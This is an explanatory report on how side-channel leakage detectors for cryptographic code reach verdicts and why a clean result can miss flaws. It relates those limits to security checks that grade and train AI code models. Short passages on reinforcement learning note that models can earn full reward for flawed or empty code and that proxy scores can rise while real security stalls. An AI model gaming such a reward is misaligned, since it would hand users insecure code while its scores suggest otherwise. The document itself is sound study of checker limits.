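# What side-channel leakage detectors show about incomplete security checks on AI-written code

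## What a side channel is, and how a security check becomes a score

A side channel is an observable effect of running a program, such as its running time or its use of the processor's cache, that reveals secret data. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Brumley, 2026), traces the subject to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the running time of a cryptographic operation can leak a private key. Several dozen tools now look for such leaks in cryptographic code. Many are dynamic leakage detectors, which run the code on chosen inputs and flag behaviour that depends on the secret, but can examine only those runs.

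Researchers now also run automated security checks on code written by AI models, and they use the results to grade the models, repair their code and train them. Like side-channel leakage detectors, these checks are incomplete. What do we learn about a program when a check that examines only some of its behaviours finds nothing, and does the answer change when a model writes code to satisfy the check?

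Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this situation one-sided verifiability. A rejection is strong evidence of a fault, because the check tests something that every correct answer must satisfy. An acceptance means only that the check found no violation of the kinds it looks for. They measure the weakness of an acceptance as the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. That probability depends on both the check and the source of the answers. With the same check, few accepted programs will be faulty if nearly all the programs submitted are good, and more will be if most are faulty.

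### A comparison that stops too early

A common example of a side channel is a function that compares a typed password with the stored one, letter by letter, and returns "no" at the first letter that differs. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* describes a case in which each comparison takes one unit of time and everything else takes none. The stored password is "oops". The function compares the lengths first, so a three-letter guess takes one unit and a four-letter guess takes at least two, which reveals the length. The guess "aaaa" fails on its first letter, after two units. So do "baaa", "caaa" and so on, until "oaaa" takes three. The attacker now knows the first letter and can find the second in the same way.

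With 26 possible letters in each place, this takes at most 104 guesses once the attacker knows the length, while guessing the whole word at once could take 456,976. MITRE's *CWE-208*, the entry for timing leaks in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists a real router whose password check stopped at the first incorrect character.

*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows the early-exit comparison alongside a simple repair, which always goes through the whole buffer, collects any differences in one variable, and checks that variable only at the end. For every input, both programs return the same answer, so testing their answers can't distinguish the leaking program from the safe one.

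### The constant-time policy

Cryptographic programmers try to prevent such leaks by following a rule about what secrets may influence. *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) both state the rule in three parts.

- **Branches must not depend on secrets.** The early exit breaks this rule, since the loop stops or continues according to the stored password.
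- **Memory addresses must not depend on secrets.** The AES cipher has a step that replaces each byte with an entry from a table of 256 bytes. The table is public, but the position of the lookup is not. On most processors the table spans four cache lines, the blocks in which a cache holds memory, and Intel points out that an observer who sees which line the program touches learns two bits about a secret key.
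- **The operands of variable-time instructions must not depend on secrets.** Some instructions take longer on some numbers than on others. Brumley gives the example of older ARM chips, on which a multiplication took between two and five clock cycles depending on how many zero bytes an operand began with.

People don't always mean all three rules when they say "constant-time". The traditional model, as Brumley calls it, covers branches and addresses but not instructions whose duration depends on their operands. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues note that many of the checking tools also test only branches and addresses. The rule on operands is harder to apply, because the list of safe instructions differs between processors and a programmer may not know which processor will run the code.

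The name is also misleading because constant-time code need not take a constant amount of time. Encrypting a long message takes longer than encrypting a short one, which is acceptable because the length of a message is normally public. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) describes the policy as a property of how data flows through a program, not of measured time. *Constant-Time Code* (Pornin, 2025) instead defines the term by the policy's goal, which is that nobody can infer anything about the secrets from timing measurements, even statistically. Pornin argues that the policy is becoming a less reliable way to reach that goal, partly because compilers can turn source code that follows the rules into machine code that does not.

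### Why one run is not enough

Stating the policy exactly requires first dividing a program's input into two parts. The secret input is what an attacker must not learn, such as a key or a stored password. The public input is everything the attacker may know, such as the typed guess or the length of a message. People decide which inputs are secret, and a tool has to take that decision as given. Conoly and colleagues give the example of a login program that is allowed to leak the username but not the passphrase.

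A trace is the record of one run: the branches the program took, the memory addresses it accessed and, under the full policy, the operands of its variable-time instructions. It contains the address of each access but not the value stored there. Write T(p, s) for the trace of a run on public input p and secret input s. A program whose behaviour is otherwise fixed by its inputs satisfies the constant-time policy if, for every public input p and every two secrets s and s′,

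T(p, s) = T(p, s′).

Suppose an attacker types "aaaa" into the faulty password check. If the stored password is "oops", the program loads one pair of letters, finds a mismatch and leaves the loop. If the password is "abcd", the program loads two pairs before leaving. The public input is the same in both runs but the traces differ, so the program violates the policy. Neither trace is wrong in itself, since loading a letter and leaving a loop are ordinary events.

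The constant-time policy differs from most of what programmers test. *Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2019) contrasts it with an ordinary safety property, which requires that nothing bad happen during a single run. A crash is visible in the run that crashes, but a violation of the constant-time policy is a difference between two runs, so no single output can show it.

Conoly and colleagues use an equivalent condition for their proofs. A program is constant-time if there is one function f, fixed in advance, such that T(p, s) = f(p) for all p and s. Somebody who knew only the public input could then predict the whole trace. The function has to be fixed in advance because, if one could choose f after seeing the secret, a function that returned the secret would meet the condition, and the definition would not exclude any program.

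Daniel and colleagues also give a toy program that shows what a few runs can miss. It has a secret number x and a public number y. If y is not zero, the program returns 0. Otherwise, it looks up entry x in a table and returns it. The branch is harmless because it depends only on y, but the lookup leaks x through the address it reads. A tester who sets y to 1 could try every value of x and find no leak, because the program never reaches the lookup and every trace is the same. Two runs with y set to 0, one with x = 0 and one with x = 1, would expose the leak.

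### Missed flaws, false alarms and soundness

A false negative is a real flaw that a check misses, as when the tester tried only y = 1. A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist. Suppose a program looks up the table entry at position x − x, where x is secret. The position is always zero, so it reveals nothing, but a coarse analysis that only checks whether x appears in the calculation would flag it.

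One pair of runs with different traces is enough to reject a program, but to accept it, an analysis must cover every public input and every pair of secrets. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, too many to run even for a single public input.

A sound analysis never accepts a program that violates the property within its stated model. It reasons about all possible runs at once instead of executing them. To do this, it usually has to approximate the program's behaviour, and cautious approximations can produce false positives. Geimer and colleagues add that a tool claimed to be sound can still produce false negatives in practice. The flaw may lie outside the model, as a slow multiplication does when the model covers only branches and addresses, or the tool may have a bug.

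Soundness also comes in degrees. *These results must be false*, by Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, ranks the types of tool by how sound they can be. Static formal analysis, which examines the program without running it, can be fully sound with respect to a leakage model. Symbolic execution, which works through the program with algebraic unknowns in place of actual inputs, is sound only up to a limit on how many times it follows each loop. Dynamic tools are typically sound only for the code they reach with the public values in their test cases. Tools that statistically compare measured running times do not guarantee soundness.

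Research on training AI models uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite way to research on leak detection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the errors that automated checks make in training, counts a wrong answer that earns a reward as a false positive, because a "positive" there is a pass. In leak detection, a positive is an alarm, so a bad program that passes is a false negative. In the rest of this report, a missed flaw is a false negative.

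### Four uses of a verdict on AI-written code

The verdict or score from an automated security check becomes a security signal when people use it to judge or improve a model's code. Such a signal has four common uses, and in three of them the check affects which code is output.

The simplest use of a security check is to grade programs after a model has written one for each of a set of tasks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks on which a model's single answer passes both the functional tests and the security tests. Requiring both makes sense because a program that does nothing is often secure. When used for grading, the check doesn't influence the code, because the model has already finished writing it.

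A developer can also use the check to choose among candidate programs. The model might write twenty programs for the same task, and the developer keeps one that passes the check or the one that scores highest. The model does not change, but the user gets that program because of its result on the check.

In repair, the findings go back to the model, which revises its program and submits it again. Le and colleagues allow up to five rounds. When their checker reports a violation, the model receives the script that triggered it, the record of the run and the reason for the verdict. Other checks return different feedback, such as a static analyser's warnings or a language model's assessment of the source code. In each case, the feedback gives the model no information about flaws the check misses.

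The fourth use is reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, each program earns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that programs with high rewards become more likely. Le and colleagues compute the reward for a program y as

r(y) = (1 − λ) · r_func(y) + λ · r_sec(y), with λ = 0.5.

Here r_func is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and r_sec comes from the security check. With the paper's own checker, r_sec is 0 only if the check's fixed rules identify a violation in an actual run. In every other case it is 1, the full score, even when the result is uncertain or the checker has gathered no evidence. This choice is reasonable because false alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and push the model towards defensive programs that do less of what the user wanted.

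Le and colleagues train the model with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four programs all pass their unit tests, but the security check flags two of them. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the two accepted programs more likely and the two flagged ones less likely. If one of the accepted programs has a flaw that the check missed, training reinforces it as strongly as the secure one.

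Other projects build the reward differently. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward of code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from a static analyser. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses the verdict of a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. The paper also adds a term that discourages large changes in length, because empty code would always count as "safe".

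A missed flaw therefore affects training as well as measurement. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which concerns functional tests, observes that this kind of training treats any program that passes as correct. It also observes that a test suite's errors on each task persist instead of varying at random between attempts, so a suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it again.

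### Proxies and held-out tests

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one they care about. The aim here is secure code, and the proxy is the check's verdict. Le and colleagues call the share of programs that pass a given check the "proxy secure rate".

Experimenters use a held-out test only for measurement and never show it to the system being optimised. In their repair experiments, Le and colleagues hold out the tests of a benchmark called CWEval, hiding them from every check they compare. A held-out test can miss flaws too, and they acknowledge that when their checker and CWEval disagree, the cause may be a vulnerability that CWEval does not catch.

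Overoptimisation occurs when a proxy score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The proxy score rises whether or not that quality improves, so experimenters also need to track a held-out test to detect the problem.

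## How dynamic leakage detectors reach a verdict, and what a clean result means

Dynamic leakage detectors look for different things, so an empty report means something different for each. ctgrind labels the secret and follows the label through a single run. Microwalk and DATA record traces of several runs and compare them. dudect measures only how long the program takes.

### Following a secret through one run

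A common mistake in C is to read from memory before the program has written anything there. Memcheck, a tool in the widely used debugging framework Valgrind, catches this by tracking which values are undefined. If the program copies an undefined value or calculates with it, memcheck marks the result as undefined too. It warns when the program uses an undefined value to decide a branch or choose a memory address.

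In a short example from Trail of Bits, a security company, a program declares a number x without setting it, computes y = x + 1, and reads entry y of a table. The warning points to both the table lookup, where the undefined value affects an address, and the place where the value originated.

Adam Langley realised that constant-time code must avoid these same two uses of a secret. In his 2010 ImperialViolet blog post, *Checking that functions are constant time with Valgrind*, he presented ctgrind, a small patch to Valgrind that lets a programmer mark a key as undefined even though it has an ordinary value. The program runs as usual, and each warning shows a branch or an address that depends on the key. This is a form of taint tracking, in which a tool labels some data and passes the label on to everything computed from that data.

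The original patch is out of date. CRoCS, a research group that keeps a directory of such tools, recommends either using Valgrind directly, since Valgrind now lets programs mark their own memory, or using a newer tool, Timecop. *Software Defenses against CPU Side-Channels* (Wichelmann, 2024) reports that Timecop's author ran it on a large collection of cryptographic code and found vulnerabilities.

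Google's cryptographic library, BoringSSL, uses the same idea. Its *Add start of infrastructure for checking constant-time properties* defines one marker that labels data as secret and another that removes the label. The second marker is necessary because some results that depend on secrets are meant to be public. A password check, for instance, has to return "yes" or "no", and the calling program will branch on the answer. But if a programmer removes the label too early, memcheck won't warn about later leaks of data that is still secret.

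Taint tracking can also raise false alarms. A simple tracker would flag the harmless lookup at position x − x from the previous section. Geimer and colleagues describe ctgrind as easy to deploy but imprecise.

### Comparing the traces of several runs

Microwalk looks for actual differences between runs. *MicroWalk* (Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2018) describes how the tool generates random inputs, runs the compiled program on each, and records a trace of its branches and memory accesses. The tester can hold some inputs constant and vary others to find out which ones affect the trace. Operating systems often place a program's data at different addresses each time it runs, which would make even constant-time code seem to leak, so Microwalk converts each address to a position within its block of memory.

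Microwalk then reduces each trace to a hash, a short number that will almost certainly differ if the traces differ. If all the hashes are the same, it has found no leak. If they differ, it estimates how much an observer would learn from the trace on average, a quantity called mutual information. Suppose there are N runs on different inputs, and the program has no randomness of its own. Sort the runs into groups with identical traces, and write n for the size of a group. The mutual information in bits is then the sum over all groups of

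(n / N) · log₂(N / n).

With 128 runs, the score is 0 if all the traces are the same, 1 if they form two groups of 64, and 7 if every trace is different. The number of runs limits the score, so a lookup that reveals eight bits of a key can score at most 7 with 128 runs but can score 8 with 256.

Microwalk can also score each instruction, which helps locate a leak. In an Intel library, it found a loop in an encryption routine that leaked information about the leading zeros of one input. The score was only 0.13 out of a possible 7 bits. The formula gives that score if 126 of the 128 runs behave identically and the other two each differ from every other run. If about one run in 64 is unusual, a test with only sixteen runs will show no difference about 78% of the time.

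*Microwalk-CI* (Wichelmann and Pätschke, 2022) improved how Microwalk locates leaks and adapted it for continuous integration, the automated checks that software projects run whenever somebody changes the code. In the older version, one secret-dependent branch could make many harmless instructions look suspicious, because it changed how many times they ran. On one elliptic-curve signature routine, the older version reported 811 lines of code, while Microwalk-CI reported 57.

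Microwalk-CI merges the traces of a program's runs into a tree. Runs share a path while they execute the same instructions, and the path splits where they jump to different places. The tool reports the instruction that caused the split, and compares the later behaviour of runs only if they are still on the same path. It also reports instructions that access different memory addresses in different runs. If all the traces are identical, it classifies the program as constant-time.

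Randomness inside the program complicates both versions. Some cryptographic code mixes random numbers into its calculations to hide the secret, a defence called blinding. Two runs with the same key can then have different traces, so a plain comparison would raise a false alarm.

DATA, short for Differential Address Trace Analysis, uses statistics to distinguish leaks from randomness that is independent of the secret. Wichelmann describes three phases. DATA first collects traces for a fixed secret and for random secrets, and aligns them in pairs to find where they differ. It then counts the addresses that occur at those places and applies Kuiper's test, which checks whether two sets of observations plausibly come from the same distribution. Independent randomness should affect both sets in the same way, while a leak can make their distributions differ. In the last phase, DATA looks for a relationship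 between the addresses and some property of the secret, such as one of its bytes or the number of ones in it. This phase takes considerable manual work because the tester has to adapt it to the algorithm.

If DATA reports no leaks, either the traces matched or the tests could not distinguish the differences between them from chance. So a clean result depends on the number of runs as well as the inputs tested.

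### Timing two classes of input

dudect, a tool from 2017, doesn't record traces at all. It runs the program many times, with a fixed secret in one class of runs and random secrets in the other, and counts the clock cycles each run takes. It then compares the two classes with Welch's t-test. If the classes have average times m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs, the test calculates

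t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The numerator of t is the difference in average time, and the denominator is an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. The detector reports a leak when t is far from zero.

Suppose the random class takes one cycle longer on average, and the standard deviation in both classes is 100 cycles. With 20,000 runs in each class, t has a magnitude of about 1, which could easily occur by chance. With two million runs in each, the magnitude is about 10, which would almost never occur by chance. Geimer and colleagues therefore say that dudect shows an implementation to be secure only up to a certain number of measurements.

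Rare leaks are especially hard to detect this way. If a secret-dependent path adds 256 cycles but only one run in 256 takes it, the average changes by one cycle. The choice of fixed secret can also hide a leak. If the running time depends on how many ones a key contains, and the fixed key contains a typical number of them, the two averages may be the same.

Timing has the advantage of not needing a list of the ways a program might leak. Geimer and colleagues point out that dudect could in theory detect leaks caused by changes in a processor's clock speed, which a trace of branches and addresses would not show. However, Wichelmann notes that dudect cannot locate leaks or find smaller ones caused by variations in memory access. Other programs on the same machine also disturb the measurements. Wichelmann cites a survey in which developers of cryptographic libraries disliked purely statistical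 tools like dudect partly because of this noise.

### When one run is enough

Suppose a program takes a different path when the first byte of its key is zero. A taint tracker flags the branch on every run that reaches it, because the condition depends on the key. A trace comparison misses the branch unless the tester uses both a key that begins with a zero byte and one that doesn't.

A clean run with a taint tracker can also cover secrets that the tester never tried, whereas sixteen identical traces cover only the sixteen secrets that produced them. If memcheck gives no warning, the condition at the first branch did not depend on the secret, so the program would have gone the same way with any other secret. The same is true of every later branch and every memory address, so all possible secrets must give the same trace for that public input. One run can therefore cover all 2^256 values of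 a key, provided that the programmer has labelled the secrets correctly and the tool has not lost track of a label.

Trace comparison is more reliable when it reports a leak. Wichelmann observes that if a program has no randomness of its own and the tester varies only the secret, any difference between its traces must come from a secret-dependent operation. The lookup at position x − x would cause no alarm, because its address never changes.

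CacheD and Abacus, which Wichelmann also reviews, combine the two approaches. They record one run, then treat the secret as an algebraic unknown and look for two values that would make an instruction on that path access different addresses, so the tester doesn't have to supply that pair.

But none of these tools can examine code that the program never reaches. A taint tracker that runs the toy program of Daniel and colleagues with y set to 1 gives no warning, however accurately it tracks the secret.

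### A leak on one public input in 256

A program might receive a public message and look up a table entry at a secret position only if the first byte of the message is zero. A random message reaches the lookup with probability 1/256. The probability that sixteen random messages all miss it is (255/256)^16, or about 94%. With a thousand messages, the probability falls to about 2%.

Those figures are for a taint tracker, which needs only one run on the leaking path. A trace comparison needs two runs on that path, with secrets that lead to different table entries. The chance of getting fewer than two is 99.8% with sixteen messages and about 10% with a thousand. If only one run takes the path, its trace may differ from the others, but that difference comes from the harmless branch on the message, and there is no second lookup to compare with the first.

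If the tester picks one random message and varies only the key, as in the definition of the constant-time policy, the test misses the path with probability 255/256, no matter how many keys the tester tries.

In general, if a fraction q of public inputs reaches the leaking path, then n independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^n.

When q is small, a 95% chance of reaching the path requires roughly 3/q runs, which is 768 in this example. A few clean runs therefore rule out only leaks on fairly common paths. About one time in twenty, sixteen runs would all miss even a path that 17% of inputs take.

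Random testing stops being practical when the condition is much rarer. If the first four bytes of the message must have one particular value, a random message meets the condition about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A million runs would miss the path 99.98% of the time, and a 95% chance of reaching it would take about 13 billion runs. With eight bytes, the same 95% chance would take more than a million years at a million runs per second.

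These probabilities describe how likely the tester is to find the leak. A leak with a low q may still be easy to exploit, because an attacker who can read the program and choose its messages can send one that meets the condition.

### Why random inputs suit cryptographic code

Wichelmann and Pätschke acknowledge that their tool, Microwalk-CI, needs good coverage of the program, because a path that never runs does not appear in the traces. They say that randomly generated test cases tend to work very well for cryptographic code, and suggest that other methods may be worth exploring for other programs.

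This is because a cipher usually performs much the same steps for every message, so most of its code runs every time, and because random keys differ in many places. A simple implementation of the RSA cryptosystem goes through a secret number bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for each 1. Two random numbers of the length RSA uses will almost certainly produce different sequences of multiplications, so two runs are enough to expose the leak.

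Wichelmann and Pätschke also tested whether their 16 inputs were enough by repeating the analysis with 64. The results did not change for most of the JavaScript libraries they examined. For the RSA code in the node-forge library, the number of leaks found rose from 223 to 255. Other leaks had hidden most of the new ones, but a small number had been missed because the original inputs did not cover enough of the code.

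One leak can hide another in Microwalk-CI. If an early leak sends all sixteen runs down separate paths in the tree, each run has nothing to be compared with, so later leaks cannot cause further splits. Wichelmann and Pätschke call this saturation and consider it an acceptable trade-off for speed, since the hidden leaks should appear once a developer has fixed the earlier ones. Saturation can't produce a completely clean result, because it occurs only when the tool has found another leak. But a developer who fixes every leak in the first report should run the test again before concluding that the code is clean.

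*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar position on coverage. Its tool protects existing programs by disguising secret data before they write it to memory. The tool uses taint tracking to find the instructions that need protection, so its test inputs must cover every path on which the program handles secrets. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues ran most programs ten times with random inputs, and one RSA implementation twenty times because its blinding made its paths vary more. They found that a few random inputs gave sufficient coverage, and suggested fuzzing, which searches for useful inputs, to improve the chances of finding every relevant path.

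These experiments support the use of random inputs for the main operations of cryptographic code, but they provide little evidence about rare paths. Going from 16 runs to 64 would usually not reveal a leak that affects one input in 256, because even 64 runs would miss it about 78% of the time. The security evaluation of Cipherfix used the same number of test cases as the original analysis, so both could easily have missed an instruction on a rare path.

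The reply is also weaker for the code around a cipher. Wichelmann and Eisenbarth say that their random tests would not scale to communication protocols or data structures. Such code often has special cases for particular formats or lengths. Geimer and colleagues mention leaks in two widely used libraries that called a vulnerable function only for certain key file formats.

### Searching for inputs by fuzzing

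Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many fuzzers also use the results of one run to choose the next inputs. AFL, one of the best known, records which branches each input makes the program take. If an input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, AFL keeps it and makes small changes to it to produce more inputs.

This helps when a program checks a rare condition in stages. Suppose a leaking path requires particular values in the first three bytes of a message, and the program checks them one after another. A random message has about one chance in 16.8 million of passing all three checks. A fuzzer can keep the first message that passes the first check and build on it, so it needs to get only one new byte right at a time. But if the program compares all three bytes in a single step, a partly correct message reaches no new branch, so the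 fuzzer can't build on it in this way.

Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a leak is a difference between two runs. DifFuzz and ct-fuzz therefore run two copies of the program with the same public input and different secrets, and search for inputs and pairs of secrets that make the copies behave differently. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) explains that the tools differ in what they count as a leak. DifFuzz works on Java programs and estimates running time by counting instructions. ct-fuzz works on C and C++ programs, treats any secret-dependent difference in the execution path as a leak, and uses a cache model to estimate memory access delays.

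A fuzzer still checks only the inputs it tries. Wichelmann reports that these two fuzzers often find a vulnerability within a few seconds, but if they don't, a longer search often finds nothing. A fuzzer that has run for a day without finding a leak may have spent most of that day on the same few code paths.

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) combines a simple fuzzer with another kind of trace comparison. The tool, released in April 2026, sorts the instructions a program executes into thirteen classes. Twelve of them cover loads, stores, fast arithmetic and slow arithmetic, each divided into integer, floating-point and vector instructions. The thirteenth contains branches and other jumps. DALC-CT reports a violation if the number of instructions in any class changes when the secret changes.

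Njungle and colleagues illustrate the method with the early-exit password check. When the stored password was "secret", one compiled version executed 242 loads for the guess "secret" and 153 for "secure". A constant-time version executed 259 loads for both. DALC-CT gave the expected verdict on all 22 programs they tested, and the fuzzer never needed more than five runs to expose a leak. But these were well-known examples, and the case studies in the paper leak on ordinary inputs. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can only detect violations for the inputs it tests, and suggest using a more intelligent fuzzer or symbolic execution to find better test inputs.

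Counting instructions also discards information. Two secret exponents with the same number of ones should give the same counts in the simple RSA-style routine, even though the program multiplies at different moments. Random exponents will usually expose that leak anyway. A table lookup at a secret position is a more serious problem, because it is always one load, whichever entry the program reads. The counts can stay the same for every possible secret, and then no fuzzer could make DALC-CT detect the leak. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not capture cache effects, but call it sufficient for verifying all logical constant-time behaviour, which is true only if the constant-time policy excludes memory addresses.

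### Four reasons for a missed flaw

A coverage gap is the set of flaws a check misses because the tester never ran the inputs or paths that reveal them. The 1-in-256 leak is an example, but whether a flaw shows up can also depend on something other than the input. Microwalk-CI reported no leaks in js-base64, a JavaScript library that converts data to and from text. Wichelmann and Pätschke note that the library contains a vulnerable implementation, which it uses only if the JavaScript system has no built-in alternative. Their system had one, so testing more random inputs would not have reached the vulnerable code.

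A tester who knows about such a condition can change it. Microsoft's cryptographic library contains two versions of AES and chooses between them according to the processor. Wichelmann and Eisenbarth altered the processor information that the library received to test both versions on one machine. They found no leaks in the version that uses the processor's built-in AES instructions and two leaks in the version for processors without them.

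A model gap is the set of flaws that a check misses because it does not look for that kind of behaviour. In his description of ctgrind, Langley assumes that the processor's basic instructions take constant time. In *curve25519*, a 2015 discussion on the OpenSSL library's mailing list, openssl-dev, a participant objected that division takes variable time on modern processors. ctgrind gives no warning when a program divides by a secret, however many times the program runs that line.

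Cipherfix addresses a more unusual gap in detectors' leakage models, the leakage of secrets through encrypted memory. Some cloud servers encrypt the memory of customers' virtual machines so that the server's operator can't read it. On the systems that Wichelmann and colleagues study, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted data. Constant-time code often swaps two values, or leaves them as they are, by writing to the same addresses in both cases. But the encrypted data changes only if the values are swapped, so an operator who watches the memory can learn the secret bit that controls the swap. The program's branches and addresses are the same either way, so a detector that compares only these correctly finds no difference.

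A tool gap is the set of flaws that a check misses because the tool cannot handle part of the program or stops early. Geimer and colleagues found that tools poorly handled vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and secrets generated while the program runs. The second problem is common in digital signatures, which often need a fresh secret number each time. A tester who varies only the key does not control that number. Saturation in Microwalk-CI is also a tool gap, because the program runs the leaking code but the tool can no longer compare it.

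A build gap is the set of flaws that a check misses because the program it examines differs from the compiled program that people use. Another participant in the OpenSSL discussion concluded that one should analyse the compiled instructions, because compilers can undo constant-time source code. Most of the dynamic detectors described here do examine a compiled program, but that closes the gap only if users receive the same one, since a different compiler or setting can produce different instructions. For example, BoringSSL's secrecy markers have no effect unless the developer compiles the library with a special validation option, so the version that memcheck examines is not exactly the version in ordinary use.

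## Experiments that run several detectors on the same code

Researchers have built dozens of leak detectors, yet people still find most side-channel vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by hand. Either the tools could not have found them, or nobody ran the tools. Geimer and colleagues investigated the first possibility by classifying 34 tools and running five of them on the same 25 cryptographic operations, then on code with known vulnerabilities. When one tool reports a leak and another does not, we can often work out which kind of gap caused the difference.

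### The tools and the benchmark

Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues (2023) count 15 dynamic and 19 static tools in *Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection*, the slides for their conference talk. Four of the dynamic tools analyse a single run, and the other eleven compare several runs.

The 34 tools check different rules. Many enforce the constant-time policy. Others require only that the sequence of cache hits and misses, in a simplified cache model, be the same for every secret. A third group assigns each instruction a fixed amount of resource use and requires the total to be the same for every secret. Such a tool would accept a table lookup at a secret position, as DALC-CT would. Geimer and colleagues consider the constant-time policy the only one of these rules that is secure against the attackers they have in mind.

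The experiments used ctgrind, Microwalk-CI, dudect, Abacus and Binsec/Rel. Developers of cryptographic libraries already use ctgrind and dudect, while the other three come from academic research.

Binsec/Rel is the only static tool of the five. It analyzes the compiled program with symbols in place of actual inputs and models two runs at once, with the same public input but different secrets. At each branch and memory access, a solver checks whether the two runs could differ. If they could, the solver produces a pair of secrets that exposes the leak.

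The toy program of Daniel and colleagues looks up entry x of a table only when the public number y is zero. If y is treated as an unknown too, the tool explores both the path where y is zero and the path where it isn't, so the tester has the advantage of not having to guess which y matters. On the first path, the tool looks for two values of x that lead to different addresses, such as 0 and 1. If the tool has explored every path and the solver finds no such pair, the program is secure within the model, up to a limit on the length of the run.

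Geimer and colleagues tested Binsec/Rel and its successor, Binsec/Rel2. The newer version can start from a snapshot of the program's memory, and it tries some preselected values before using a solver, which is slower.

The 25 operations came from three libraries. OpenSSL is among the most widely used, MbedTLS is popular on embedded devices, and BearSSL is a smaller library whose author states clearly which functions are constant-time. The experimenters could check the tools' results against those statements. The operations included encryption with AES and ChaCha20, decryption with RSA, and signing with ECDSA and EdDSA, two schemes based on elliptic curves. Each tool had an hour per operation. Microwalk recorded 16 runs, the number its developers recommend.

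### Why a dynamic tool could not answer "secure"

Geimer and colleagues recorded one of three verdicts for each tool and operation: "secure", "insecure" or "unknown". A dynamic tool's verdict could only be "insecure" or "unknown", because a limited number of runs can expose a leak but cannot rule one out. A static tool's verdict could be "secure" if the tool explored everything and found no leak, but was "unknown" if it ran out of time or stopped early without finding one.

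BearSSL's bit-sliced version of AES avoids secret-dependent lookups by replacing the tables with logical operations. Binsec/Rel2, Abacus, ctgrind and Microwalk all reported zero violations in it, but the verdict was "secure" for Binsec/Rel2 and "unknown" for the other three.

Across the whole benchmark, Binsec/Rel2 classified ten operations as secure and twelve as insecure, and left three unknown. ctgrind classified fourteen as insecure and Microwalk fifteen, and both left the rest unknown. Abacus reached a verdict on five and dudect on seven. These totals don't show which tool is best, because some of the "insecure" verdicts were false alarms and some concerned leaks that nobody could exploit.

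### Agreement on ciphers, disagreement on RSA and ECDSA

The tools' results mostly agreed for symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, but differed widely for RSA and ECDSA. The table shows how many violations each tool reported for eight of the operations. The column for dudect gives its verdict instead, because dudect does not count violations.

| Operation | Binsec/Rel2 | Abacus | ctgrind | Microwalk | dudect |
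|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-CBC with tables, BearSSL | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | insecure |
| AES-CBC bit-sliced, BearSSL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| AES-GCM, OpenSSL's standard interface | 0, stopped early | 0 | 70 | 8 | unknown |
| RSA (OAEP), BearSSL | 2 | crashed | 87 | 0 | unknown |
| RSA (OAEP), OpenSSL | 1 | crashed | 546 | 61 | insecure |
| ECDSA, BearSSL | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | unknown |
| ECDSA, MbedTLS | 0, stopped early | 0 | 50 | 132 | insecure |
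| ECDSA, OpenSSL | 1 | 0 | 14 | 28 | unknown |

The detectors disagree partly because they count leaks differently. If the same secret value leaks at several places in the code, Binsec/Rel2 reports it once, while ctgrind reports each place. Geimer and colleagues observe that OpenSSL and MbedTLS protect these RSA and ECDSA operations with blinding, so the violations would not be exploitable in practice. The count of 546 is therefore not the number of ways an attacker could steal a key.

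What a detector reports also depends on its speed and how far into the code it gets. RSA and ECDSA work with numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long, which the libraries handle with special routines. In OpenSSL and MbedTLS, the few violations that Binsec/Rel2 reported were in routines that convert these numbers before the operation under test runs. Binsec/Rel2 often reached its one-hour limit before finishing the analysis. ctgrind follows a single run, so it finished in less than two seconds on every operation, but it produced a long list for the developer to interpret. dudect needed a new key for every measurement, and for RSA in MbedTLS and BearSSL it ran out of time before completing a single batch.

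The detectors did not fully agree even on symmetric ciphers. On MbedTLS's AES-GCM, Binsec/Rel2 and Abacus reported 84 violations, ctgrind 76 and Microwalk 71. ctgrind reported fewer because a bug in Valgrind can drop one of two consecutive leaks, and Microwalk left out leaks whose estimated size was too small. dudect also missed the leak in OpenSSL's table-based AES. That code loads its tables into the cache before using them, which removes most of the difference in running time, but the addresses it accesses still depend on the key. This is a model gap, since dudect measures only total time.

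### Two branches in BearSSL

BearSSL aims to be constant-time throughout, but ctgrind and Binsec/Rel2 both flagged its RSA and ECDSA code. Geimer and colleagues inspected the alerts and found that the RSA code computes the length of the secret primes by counting their nonzero bytes, and that this count affects which branches the program takes. The ECDSA code exits early if the key is not well formed. In both cases, the program's path depends on a secret, which the constant-time policy forbids.

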